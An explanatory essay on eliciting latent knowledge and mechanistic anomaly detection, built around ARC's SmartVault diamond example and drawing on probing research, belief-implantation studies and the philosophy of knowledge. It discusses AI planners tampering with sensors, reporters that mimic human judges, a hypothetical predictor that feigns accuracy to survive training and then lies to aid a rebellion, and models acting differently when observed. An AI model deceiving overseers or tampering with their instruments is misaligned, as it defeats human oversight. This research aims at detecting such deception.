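# Detecting from a model's internals whether it believes something for the usual reason

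## The diamond, the cameras and the proposed detector

A neural network can produce the same output through different internal computations. A model that predicts camera footage may output a picture of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there, or because it predicts that someone will fake the picture. A viewer cannot tell which from the picture alone. This problem arises wherever people choose actions by their predicted results and can check those results only through instruments. AI safety researchers have proposed distinguishing the two cases by examining the model's internal computation instead of trusting its answers to questions.

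Much of the theory comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what their operators want. This kind of detection has no settled name, and nearly all the work on it appears under one of two headings. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would conclude. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging inputs on which a model produces a familiar output by an unfamiliar internal mechanism.

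### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC, introduced the example that most later work uses. An owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building with many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room, such as locks and motors). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The system's central part is the predictor, a trained model that takes the camera's past observations and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a planner searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video looks good.

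This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to understand the plans. A person can recognise a video of a safe diamond even when the commands that lead to it are far too complicated to follow. But the arrangement is open to sensor tampering, which means making the sensors report a good outcome that has not happened. The planner ranks plans by what the camera shows, so it gives the same rank to a plan that feeds the camera a false image, or swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, as to one that keeps the thief out.

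The diamond's owners could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat all the sensors together. Owners who must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system are also in an unstable position. Sending a person to look has the same problem, because the inspector is in effect another sensor, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspector's report itself.

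The predictor, though, seems to hold the missing information. It could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one unless some part of its computation kept track of the tampering. In this loose sense the predictor "knows" that the picture is false, and the problem is how to extract that knowledge.

### Why asking the model is not enough

A natural approach is to give the predictor a second output, which the 2021 report calls the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on situations simple enough for human labellers to be confident of the answer, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope that the reporter also answers correctly in situations no human can follow.

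Two different reporters would pass this training. To state the difference exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have no such variable, only one for each point in space that records what is there. "The diamond is in the vault" is then a human-facing belief, meaning one that people state in their own terms but that the model may represent in different terms.

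The "direct translator" works out the human's variable from the predictor's variables by searching the positions for the diamond and answering accordingly. The "human simulator" takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor and answers with what a person would infer from them. Wherever the labellers judge correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and so have the same training error. They differ on tampering that no human could spot, where the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake.

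Better labels only partly solve the problem. The 2021 report considers having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what actually happened. A reporter that imitates the onlookers would get some of these labels wrong, but one that imitates an ideally thorough human, who checks for every trick another human could have devised, would not. That reporter would fail only on tricks that rely on knowledge no human has, such as an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a transistor effect unknown to human physics. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but the same problem would remain as long as the predictor's knowledge exceeds what people can learn with that help.

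Rewarding simplicity is also not enough, because the human simulator may end up simpler than a translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the complexity of that model stays fixed as the predictor grows. Translation may keep getting more complex as the predictor becomes larger and stranger.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this worry. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph that links facts about the environment, the AI's decisions and the reward. A fact is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it, in which case the reward cannot depend on it directly. An honest answer is the one the AI believes is most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every AI that performs optimally on the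 training objective under any change in the environment simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest AI or a simulator. The paper's example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say give the same answer unless the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

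The theorem about a perfect evaluator proves less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but leaves open how likely honesty is. It also assumes that training does not favour any optimally performing AI over another. Real training methods do favour some solutions, but nobody has shown whether they would favour the translator or the simulator. Friedl and colleagues also assume that developers and AI share one set of variables, so the theorem does not address the mismatch between the human's net and the predictor's. The theorem does establish that correct labels alone cannot select the translator over the simulator, so the selection has to depend on something other than behaviour.

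### Looking inside

A model's internals offer two kinds of evidence, its weights and its activations. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they determine how the model turns any input into an output. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true.

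The main reason to look at a model's internals is that two computations can agree on every labelled case and still differ in their steps. There is also some evidence that activations carry information the output does not show. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) collects findings that signals in a language model's activations can predict whether a generated claim is true, even when the text misleads. It also describes how researchers, without using truth labels, have found directions in activation space that track truth. Harris and colleagues conclude that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it.

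This makes it reasonable to look, but it does not make a probe a solution. A probe that researchers fit to human labels is itself a small reporter and has the same ambiguity. "True" and "people think it true" coincide on statements that people can check, so the probe might have found either. Christiano and colleagues raise the possibility that an investigator might find a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond" and mistake it for one that tracks the diamond. They expect the hardest cases to be those in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, described its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

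### From reasons for consistency to a detector

An appendix to the 2021 report suggested a way around this. People expect certain regularities. For example, things fall when someone lets go of them, and a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes is probably there after eleven. A reporter's answers should respect such regularities, and the direct translator and the human simulator can both give answers that do so equally well, but for different reasons. The translator exposes some structure inside the predictor that corresponds to the regularity, while the simulator relies largely on searching for a consistent story that fits the video. A training method that could trace these reasons might be able to favor the translator.

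Christiano and colleagues said this was probably the approach that excited them most, but they admitted that it was "unfortunately pretty vague", and they had no definition of a reason. Even so, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which sets out joint work by Christiano and Xu, reported in 2022 that the center had shifted over the past year to focusing almost entirely on this approach.

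The 2022 version is simpler in one respect, because it has no reporter. The thing to explain is now the consistency of the predictor's images rather than that of a reporter's answers. An image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, in which different cameras give matching views and the stone looks the same from one frame to the next. Something in the predictor's weights and inputs must explain such a specific pattern, and it should be different when the diamond is really going to stay put than when a thief has arranged a substitute. A central question in ARC's research is still what would count as a satisfactory explanation.

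In the proposal, the usual reason is the mechanism that explains the prediction in the trusted set, which consists of cases where developers know or assume that things look good because they are good. A contrived cause is any other mechanism that produces the same prediction, such as a faked camera image or a replica diamond.

### What the detector takes in and gives out

The detector receives three things:

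- the model, including its weights and whatever activations it produces on a given input;
- the trusted set;
- a new input on which the model once more predicts that the diamond will appear safe.

The detector should determine whether the model makes this prediction for the usual reason. It gets no labelled examples of tampering. If developers had a representative set of such examples, they could train an ordinary classifier and would need the proposed detector much less.

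Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) define the problem formally in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. A defender has a network's trained weights and a small trusted set of samples on which the network behaves normally, but doesn't know how it was trained. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it. The Alignment Research Center treats this as a matter of degree. Let f be a function that runs the model and measures some property of its output, such as whether the predicted video shows a safe diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x′, the detector should estimate how much of the difference f(x′) − E[f] comes from the usual reasons and how much from something new.

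Working detectors also return a number. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, record a language model's activations (or other internal features) on trusted prompts, fit a description of what is typical, and give each new prompt an anomaly score. A user who wants a yes or no must choose a threshold. Johnston and colleagues suggest that flagged cases could then be investigated more closely or thrown out.

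The word "mechanistic" means that the detector looks for unusual processing inside the model, rather than unusual inputs. Footage of the vault during a power cut might look unlike anything in the trusted set, even though the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason, which is that it is there. A swap might also go unnoticed in footage that looks like a typical quiet afternoon.

A miss occurs when the model predicts the good picture through a contrived cause and the detector doesn't flag it, and a false alarm occurs when the detector flags a prediction made for the usual reason. For the vault's owner, a false alarm wastes a usable plan or an hour of someone's time, whereas a miss can mean losing the diamond. Misses are also likely to matter more than their frequency on random inputs suggests, because the planner searches through a great many plans and can find any kind of tampering that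 the detector passes. ARC therefore leans towards caution and would treat a prediction as abnormal when it cannot rule out an abnormal reason. This caution has a limit, because a detector that flagged everything would never miss but would be useless.

False alarms are hard to avoid partly because the trusted cases come from situations people understand well enough to vouch for, and those tend to be easy. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fits a detector on easy questions alone and then tests it on hard ones. Such a detector must not mistake difficulty for deceit. A harder case is a vault that foils a robber with a clever new defence when the trusted set contains no robberies. The diamond is safe, but a flag is correct under the specification because the mechanism that protected it is new, even though the owner would consider the flag a false alarm.

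The detector need not produce anything a human can read. Christiano and colleagues illustrate why with a man called Bob, who replies "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Bob has some usual mechanism for recalling and reporting facts. If a tiny machine in his brain had instead worked out the answer and moved his neurons to produce it, his reply would have a different cause, even though nobody can explain in detail how ordinary recall works. Similarly, a detector could register that the predictor's usual mechanism is not at work without describing that mechanism or its replacement. Keenan and colleagues regard full reverse-engineering of large networks as intractable, and see detection as a way to decide which cases to hand over for closer study.

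*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how networks work internally, says that a detector might not need deep descriptions of what each mechanism is for, but that its users must still be confident about what counts as a single mechanism. According to the review, the leading methods for breaking networks into parts identify which learned features are active on an input, but not yet which mechanisms are active.

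## What it is to believe something for its usual reason

Someone who says that a model predicts a diamond for the usual reason could have any of four claims in mind:

- The diamond is in the vault.
- The model represents the diamond as being in the vault.
- The model predicts pictures that show a diamond.
- The model predicts those pictures because it represents the diamond as being in the vault.

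The detector tests the last claim, which implies that the model represents the diamond as present and predicts the pictures, but implies nothing about what is actually in the vault. A detector is needed only when the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond, which leaves six combinations.

| Diamond there? | Model represents it as there? | Does that representation produce the pictures? | Example |
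|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model expects a quiet night and gets one |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model expects a quiet night, but a thief gets in |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model expects a recording on the camera and an untouched diamond behind it, and is right |
| No | Yes | No | The model expects the same, but the diamond has gone |
| Yes | No | No | The model expects a theft behind a recording, but the thief gives up |
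| No | No | No | The model expects a theft behind a recording, and it happens |

A perfect detector would pass the first two rows and flag the other four, so its verdict would not always match whether the diamond is safe. It would flag two cases in which the diamond is safe, and pass one in which a thief surprises everyone, including the model. Reading the model's internals cannot reveal that theft, because the model has not registered it. A model that tampers without registering that it is doing so raises a similar problem.

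### The faked camera and the real diamond

The most awkward combination is a faked camera feed with the diamond still in place. Philosophers discussed this kind of case long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, Goldman (1967) describes a man with a vase directly in front of him. A hologram of a different vase blocks his view of it, and when a laser lights up the hologram, he believes there is a vase in front of him. He is right, but he does not see that the vase is there, because the real vase plays no part in producing his belief.

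There is a good argument for flagging a plan if the recording would show a diamond whether or not one was there. If the diamond survives under such a plan, it does so for some reason other than the planner's search. However, flagging the plan may lead the owner to throw away one that works.

A direct translator, by contrast, would answer yes if the owner asked whether the diamond was in the vault, because the model represents the diamond as there. Eliciting latent knowledge and mechanistic anomaly detection give the same result for an ordinary theft. They give different results here because translation needs only the model's representation of the diamond, while anomaly detection also needs the link from that representation to the pictures.

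Goldman adds that the man might still know about the vase if somebody with a clear view told him. Similarly, suppose a plan covers the camera's lens with a small screen showing live footage of the diamond from a second camera behind the screen. The first camera's pictures depend on the diamond again, but by an unfamiliar route. Whether the model predicts them for the usual reason depends on how much of the route counts as part of that reason.

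### Reasons in the modelled world and reasons in the computation

The sentence "the model predicts a diamond because..." can be completed with two kinds of cause. One is a cause in the world as the model represents it, such as light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, which keeps the image the same from frame to frame. The other is a cause in the model's own computation, where certain weights and activations lead to certain pixels. The two are easy to confuse. The Alignment Research Center, for example, writes of "predicting a diamond on camera because a diamond is in the room". But when the model predicts that a diamond will be in the room an hour from now, only its representation of that future diamond can affect the prediction, not the diamond itself.

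People also explain a prediction by its history, saying that the model predicts diamonds because its developers trained it to match reality. The Alignment Research Center excludes this kind of reason, because the weights and inputs should be enough to explain the behaviour.

Under the proposal, the reason must be part of the model's computation, because the computation produces the output and a detector can examine it. But the detector is useful only if differences in the modelled world show up in the computation. The hope is that they do when a predictor simulates physics in detail. An explanation of why its predicted images stay the same would rely on the step where the simulated atoms stay in place, and that step would fail in a simulated theft.

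One of the two kinds of reason can change without the other in several ways. For example, a model may reach the same view of the world by different computations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that a single language model can contain memorised fragments of text, statistics about short word sequences and compact circuits that capture a general rule. A predictor might simulate the vault on one input and on another apply a rule of thumb that a room where nothing is moving will stay that way. It would represent the diamond as safe both times, but a detector trained only on cases of simulation might raise an alarm when the predictor used the rule of thumb.

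Conversely, a list of the network's active parts might look normal during sensor tampering. A simulator with one general rule for light would apply it to light from a diamond and to light from a screen, so only the values passing through the active parts would differ. A detector would have to trace how those values produce the picture.

Some computational reasons have no counterpart in the modelled world. One test case that the Alignment Research Center suggests for language models is a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may write the wrong answer for a reason inside the story, because it predicts that the character would not know the right answer or would lie, or for a reason outside the story, because the model itself lacks the right answer.

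The same source describes a more dangerous version, a video predictor whose goal is to produce paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must to survive. After deployment it gives deliberately false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Such a model could represent the vault as empty and the cameras as working, and still output video of a diamond. Nobody in the world it models fakes the pictures, so a search of that world for tampering would find none. The fault is in the step from what the model represents to what it outputs.

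### When a model believes something

All this assumes that a model's representations are comparable to beliefs. Some researchers doubt that they can be. Murray Shanahan, for instance, has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Similarly, a model might track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

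Whether any model does so is an open question for Herrmann and Levinstein, and they think the usual ways of finding out work badly. Researchers can measure how strongly a person believes something by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. Researchers do have full access to its weights and activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for an internal mark of truth, and they propose four standards for it:

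- *Accuracy*: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to logical combinations of sentences and survive rephrasing.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model tends to use the representation, in the way one uses a belief, to determine its output.

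A representation can meet each standard by degrees, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. No standard is enough by itself. Earlier researchers trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence doesn't single out truth either, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as consistent a property as "this is true". There is weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction in activation space that marks truth seems to differ between positively and negatively phrased statements about the same cities.

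Researchers test whether a model uses a supposed internal mark of truth by changing it and seeing whether the model's answers get worse. Beckmann and Queloz describe an intervention on a different kind of representation. Researchers at Anthropic had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. The feature might have accompanied mentions of the bridge without affecting the output, so they set it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can change the output, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence about what it contributes at ordinary levels.

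Use is the standard closest to the detector's task, because it connects what a model represents to what it outputs. But it describes a tendency, and the detector has to judge a single prediction. A predictor could use its representation of the diamond on a thousand quiet nights, then on the next night base its predicted picture on its forecast of a looped recording. The representation would still meet all four standards. Uniformity matters less here than it does for a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein require it largely because people couldn't systematically use a scattered representation, but a detector that doesn't translate the model's beliefs might work with one.

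### How deep an implanted belief goes

A model can also repeat a claim without believing it in any stronger sense. Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied this in *Believe It or Not* (October 2025) by planting false claims in language models and measuring how far the claims behaved like ordinary knowledge, which they called belief depth. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

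They used 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were about conceivable earlier events, or were subtle technical errors or egregious falsehoods such as an inverse cube law of gravity. They planted one claim at a time, usually in Llama 3.3 70B, by stating it in the model's instructions, editing the model's weights directly, or training the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents that presupposed the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

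Direct editing did poorly throughout. The other two methods both got the model to use the claims. For example, a model that had learned from synthetic documents that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when it wrote code for an oven. When a second model argued against the claim for four turns, models that had only received instructions often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. Extra reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test of six claims on another model, Qwen3-32B. The egregious claims were less stable. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

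Slocum and colleagues first trained ordinary truth probes on the models' activations, using 200 general-knowledge questions. For most claims, these probes classed the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, both in the document-trained models and in the models that had only been given instructions. Such a probe therefore cannot distinguish a claim the model will defend from one it is only going along with.

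In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the other. The probes caught most of the falsehoods. Among those planted with documents, however, they missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers caution that a detectable difference does not prove disbelief. One probe partly relied on how normal a statement seemed, perhaps because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

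In the vault example, a deeply planted false belief would lead the predictor to make an honest mistake. If someone had trained it to believe falsely that a certain lock cannot be picked, it would represent the diamond as safe and predict the pictures for that reason. The belief would have an unusual origin, but the prediction could still arise in the usual way.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

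Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal methods can find beliefs unless researchers first study what a model does across many settings. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, perhaps without believing it. Acceptance changes with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays fairly constant across contexts. Yet accepted claims also guide output, turn up across subjects and have to be somewhat consistent, so a representation could pass Herrmann and Levinstein's tests and still be an acceptance. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe trained on labels is too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief, and that researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes.

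Neuroscientists studying weakly electric fish had been applying electrical signals to the fish's whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces narrow, local signals. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, people who look inside a language model may find the concepts they brought with them. For example, probes of a model that plays the board game Othello give very different results depending on whether researchers label the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

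A defender of internal methods can accept much of this. Researchers can change the stakes and read the activations at the same time, and Slocum and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes. Friedman and Duede themselves think work on internals is worth pursuing. They also grant that models' reports about themselves are often misleading, that a model may behave strategically when it detects that it is being observed, and that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. These concessions matter for the vault, where behaviour on other inputs could guide a search inside the model, but researchers cannot tell from the picture alone which mechanism produced it.

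The detector may also need less than Friedman and Duede demand. It has to recognise the mechanism at work in the trusted set, and it can do that without anyone deciding whether the mechanism counts as belief or acceptance. Their objection still matters when choosing the trusted cases. If every case shows a quiet night, "the diamond is there" and "nothing in the room has moved" are both true every time, and a detector might learn the second instead of the first. The trusted set would need more varied situations to separate the two.

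### What a belief rests on

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, has long dealt with people who are right for the wrong reason. Goldman's 1967 paper begins with a version of an example by Edmund Gettier. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, having picked the city at random. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge. Goldman argues that this is because Brown's being in Barcelona has nothing to do with why Smith holds the belief. He proposes that a person knows an empirical fact if and only if the fact is causally connected "in an 'appropriate' way" with the person's believing it.

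Beliefs about the future seem to break this rule, because a later event cannot cause an earlier belief. Goldman's solution is to allow a common cause. If a man tells a friend on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, his intention causes both the friend's belief and the trip. A predictor is in a similar position, since the state of the vault affects both what the camera has already observed and what will happen to the diamond. But if the man changes his mind and kidnappers then force him downtown at gunpoint on Monday, the friend's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because the man's intention didn't cause the trip.

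Goldman's theory connects a belief to a fact in the world, but the detector has to trace a connection between two things inside the model. That connection is closer to what philosophers call the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. A person can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. In an example by Keith Lehrer, a lawyer finds a complicated but sound argument that his client did not commit a certain murder. The argument alone cannot overcome his wish to see the case closed, and he believes in his client's innocence only because of a card reading. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know that the client was innocent. Goldman found this unconvincing, because the cards alone fix the belief. The detector has to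 classify such cases as Goldman does. A predictor that represents the diamond as safe but takes its picture from a forecast recording also has a good reason that plays no part in producing its answer.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists several accounts of what makes a reason the basis of a belief. One appeals to the reasons people would give if asked. For a model, this would mean trusting its answers, which the proposal is meant to avoid relying on. Another account requires that the reason seem good to the believer. Keith Korcz's *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* gives an example that counts against requiring such awareness, in which customers in a bar believe that it sells hot pretzels because of subliminal messages they never noticed.

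A dispositional account is more promising for a machine. It holds, roughly, that a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. Researchers could simulate that loss by deleting the model's representation of the diamond and checking whether the predicted picture changes. But this test can mislead if, for example, the plan includes a recording that starts only if the diamond disappears. Deleting the diamond from the model's forecast would start the recording, so the predicted picture would stay the same even though the diamond had been producing it until then.

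### Why "the appropriate way" has resisted definition

On the most common account, a belief rests on the reason that causes it. This account has trouble with deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes a belief by the wrong route. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This belief rattles him, so he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for it.

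Goldman's theory of knowledge has the same difficulty. *An Application in Epistemology* (2021), a Harvard seminar handout, imagines someone who falls downstairs and hits their head. The injury gives them all sorts of wild beliefs, one of which happens to be that they have just hit their head. Goldman's answer for beliefs that rest on inference is that the believer must correctly reconstruct the important links between the fact and the belief. This deals with the case of a newspaper reader who arrives at the truth only because he overlooks a misprinted "not". But Goldman admits that it is hard to say in general which links are important.

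Philosophers have tried to repair the causal account of basing in several ways, and the repairs fare differently when applied to a predictor:

- Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. Seeing Sylvia reaches the belief about the leg only through the tea and the pain, so it drops out. But so do the early steps of any long inference, and a network's representation of a diamond may pass through many layers before it affects a pixel.
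- Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. Ye allows this to be a simple kind of awareness that even young children could have. A predictor may have nothing like it.
- Korcz requires every link in the chain to be a belief, a reason or an inference, which excludes the spilled tea. He concedes that it is hard to say exactly which events count as internal. In the vault the restriction would not help anyway, since the computation that forecasts a faked picture never leaves the network.
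- John Turri requires that the causing display one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. This is the closest to the idea of a usual mechanism, and Blake-Turner notes that causal theorists have begun to turn to dispositions for a solution. It still has to explain when a chain displays a trait and when it merely sets one off.

Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* calls the choice of qualifying causes a "vexed problem". The problem is hard partly because causal chains go wrong in very different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions glitches in the brain, wandering thoughts, wishful thinking and strong emotions. No single added condition obviously excludes them all, and one broad enough to do so tends to contain a word such as "nondeviant" or "important", which itself needs defining.

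By 1976 Goldman had dropped the requirement that a fact must be causally connected with a belief for the belief to be knowledge. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), he imagines Henry, who looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing barn fronts. The barn causes Henry's belief through ordinary eyesight, but Goldman thinks most people would deny that Henry knows it is a barn, because he would have made the same judgement about a fake. This is only a small problem for the detector, which doesn't have to show that a prediction is knowledge, only that it arises in the usual way, as Henry's belief does.

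Goldman's earlier method may be more useful for this kind of detection than his definition. He pointed to clear examples of seeing or remembering, counted any process of the same kind, and left it to science to describe the process. The trusted set works the same way, so developers don't have to define "appropriate" for every mind and every belief. But examples don't settle what makes a new process the same kind. If a screen over the camera's lens relays a live picture of the diamond, the image still depends on the diamond, but light from the diamond no longer enters the original camera. Every trusted case fits both "the image depends on the diamond" and "light from the diamond enters the camera", so the cases alone cannot determine whether the relay should raise an alarm.

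## Testing whether the usual explanation covers a new case

Developers cannot tell from trusted cases alone whether a new mechanism is of the same kind as the old one. In the Alignment Research Center post of November 2022, Christiano proposes that they first work out why the model so often predicts a safe diamond across the trusted set. When the model predicts one in a new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it. A step in the explanation can fail in the new case even though the predicted picture looks the same as before.

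### The function, the trusted set and the new input

D is the trusted set and x* is the new input. As before, the function f runs the model and turns some property of its output into a number, and E[f] is its average over D. Christiano assumes that f varies across D and that developers have some explanation of why. The test is how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for.

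Suppose f is 1 when the predictor outputs a video of a safe diamond and 0 otherwise, and 60% of the plans in D lock the vault door. If the door is locked, the diamond stays and the camera shows it; otherwise a thief takes it and the camera shows an empty pedestal. E[f] is then 0.6, and the state of the door explains all the variation in f. Now the planner proposes a new plan, x*, for which the predictor shows a safe diamond, so f(x*) is 1, or 0.4 above the average. If x* locks the door, the usual explanation accounts for all of the 0.4. If x* leaves the door open and feeds the camera a recording, the usual explanation gives 0, and some other mechanism must account for the full difference between 0 and 1.

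Real explanations would be far messier. A very simple predictor might represent objects such as diamonds as basic elements, with a built-in assumption that they last. A more complex one might simulate atoms and light, and the diamond's persistence would be a complicated consequence of the physics. Christiano does not expect anyone to prove that such a simulation keeps diamonds in place, so the proposal needs a weaker kind of explanation than a proof. In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation.

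One of Christiano's examples shows why the detector has to look for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs. A language model writes that one event happened at 12:03 pm and another at 12:04 pm. It may believe that the events were a minute apart, or that somebody scheduled the second almost exactly 24 hours after the first. The text looks ordinary either way, so a detector that examined only the text would miss the difference. Conversely, if the trusted set contained only newspaper reports, a story set on a space station would be an unusual input, but the model might still write 12:04 because it believes the events were a minute apart.

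### Gliders

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the test to a world simple enough to follow completely. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell to the right and one cell down after four steps, as long as the space around it is empty.

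Imagine scientists who know none of this and cannot see the grid. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, which fire when their cells are alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. Call it an "A-B pattern" when A fires and B fires 100 timesteps later. If the sensors were independent, this pattern would occur on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps, but it occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it is made of.

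They then train a model that turns a random string of bits into realistic sensor readings. The model happens to do this by internally filling a large grid with 10% of its cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 steps and outputting what each sensor would have reported. It reproduces the surprising frequency of A-B patterns. Gliders are now latent structure in the model, meaning they produce a pattern in its outputs without being outputs themselves.

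ARC looks for the explanation with a heuristic argument, a step-by-step estimate that treats quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. The simplest version treats all cells as independent. If 10% of cells are alive at the start, it correctly estimates that about 5% are alive after one step. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.75% after two steps, which is too low because the states of neighbouring cells are by then strongly correlated. The estimate soon falls almost to zero, whereas a real grid keeps some stable debris. The argument's main defect for the scientists is that it treats the two sensors as independent, so it doesn't explain the A-B pattern.

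A better argument describes a chain of events that would produce the pattern:

1. The starting grid happens to contain the five cells of a glider, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
2. Nothing gets in the glider's way, which is likely if most cells are empty.
3. If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

ARC states the figure of 0.004% without deriving it, but simple arithmetic gives the same number. Five particular cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider heading in a given direction has four shapes in its cycle. Ignoring the nearby cells that have to be dead, this gives a rate of about 0.004% per timestep for A-B patterns, which is forty times the rate under independence but only two-fifths of the true rate. The argument leaves out gliders that form later in the run and underestimates the ash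 that might block the way. ARC considers the estimate poor but easy to improve.

The scientists can now test whether a glider caused a particular A-B pattern by checking the model's grid for that run to see whether the five cells appeared and the path stayed clear. If both things happened, a glider caused the pattern. If not, the cause was coincidence or some other mechanism. The sensor readings are identical in the two cases, so the check has to use the grid. This explanation is short enough that the scientists could also read it and learn what a glider is. ARC doubts that anyone could do the same for a system with trillions of parameters, and wants a check that a computer can carry out without anyone understanding the explanation.

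ARC describes several cases that would fool the sensors. One glider might cross A and a different one might cross B at the right moment. Or a glider might cross A and hit debris, creating a new glider that heads towards B. Neither case counts as a glider travelling from A to B, because no single glider makes the whole trip along a clear path. A glider might also start to fall apart after hitting one piece of debris and recover by hitting another. ARC thinks this would probably fail the test too, unless such lucky collisions were common enough in the training data to be a substantial part of the explanation.

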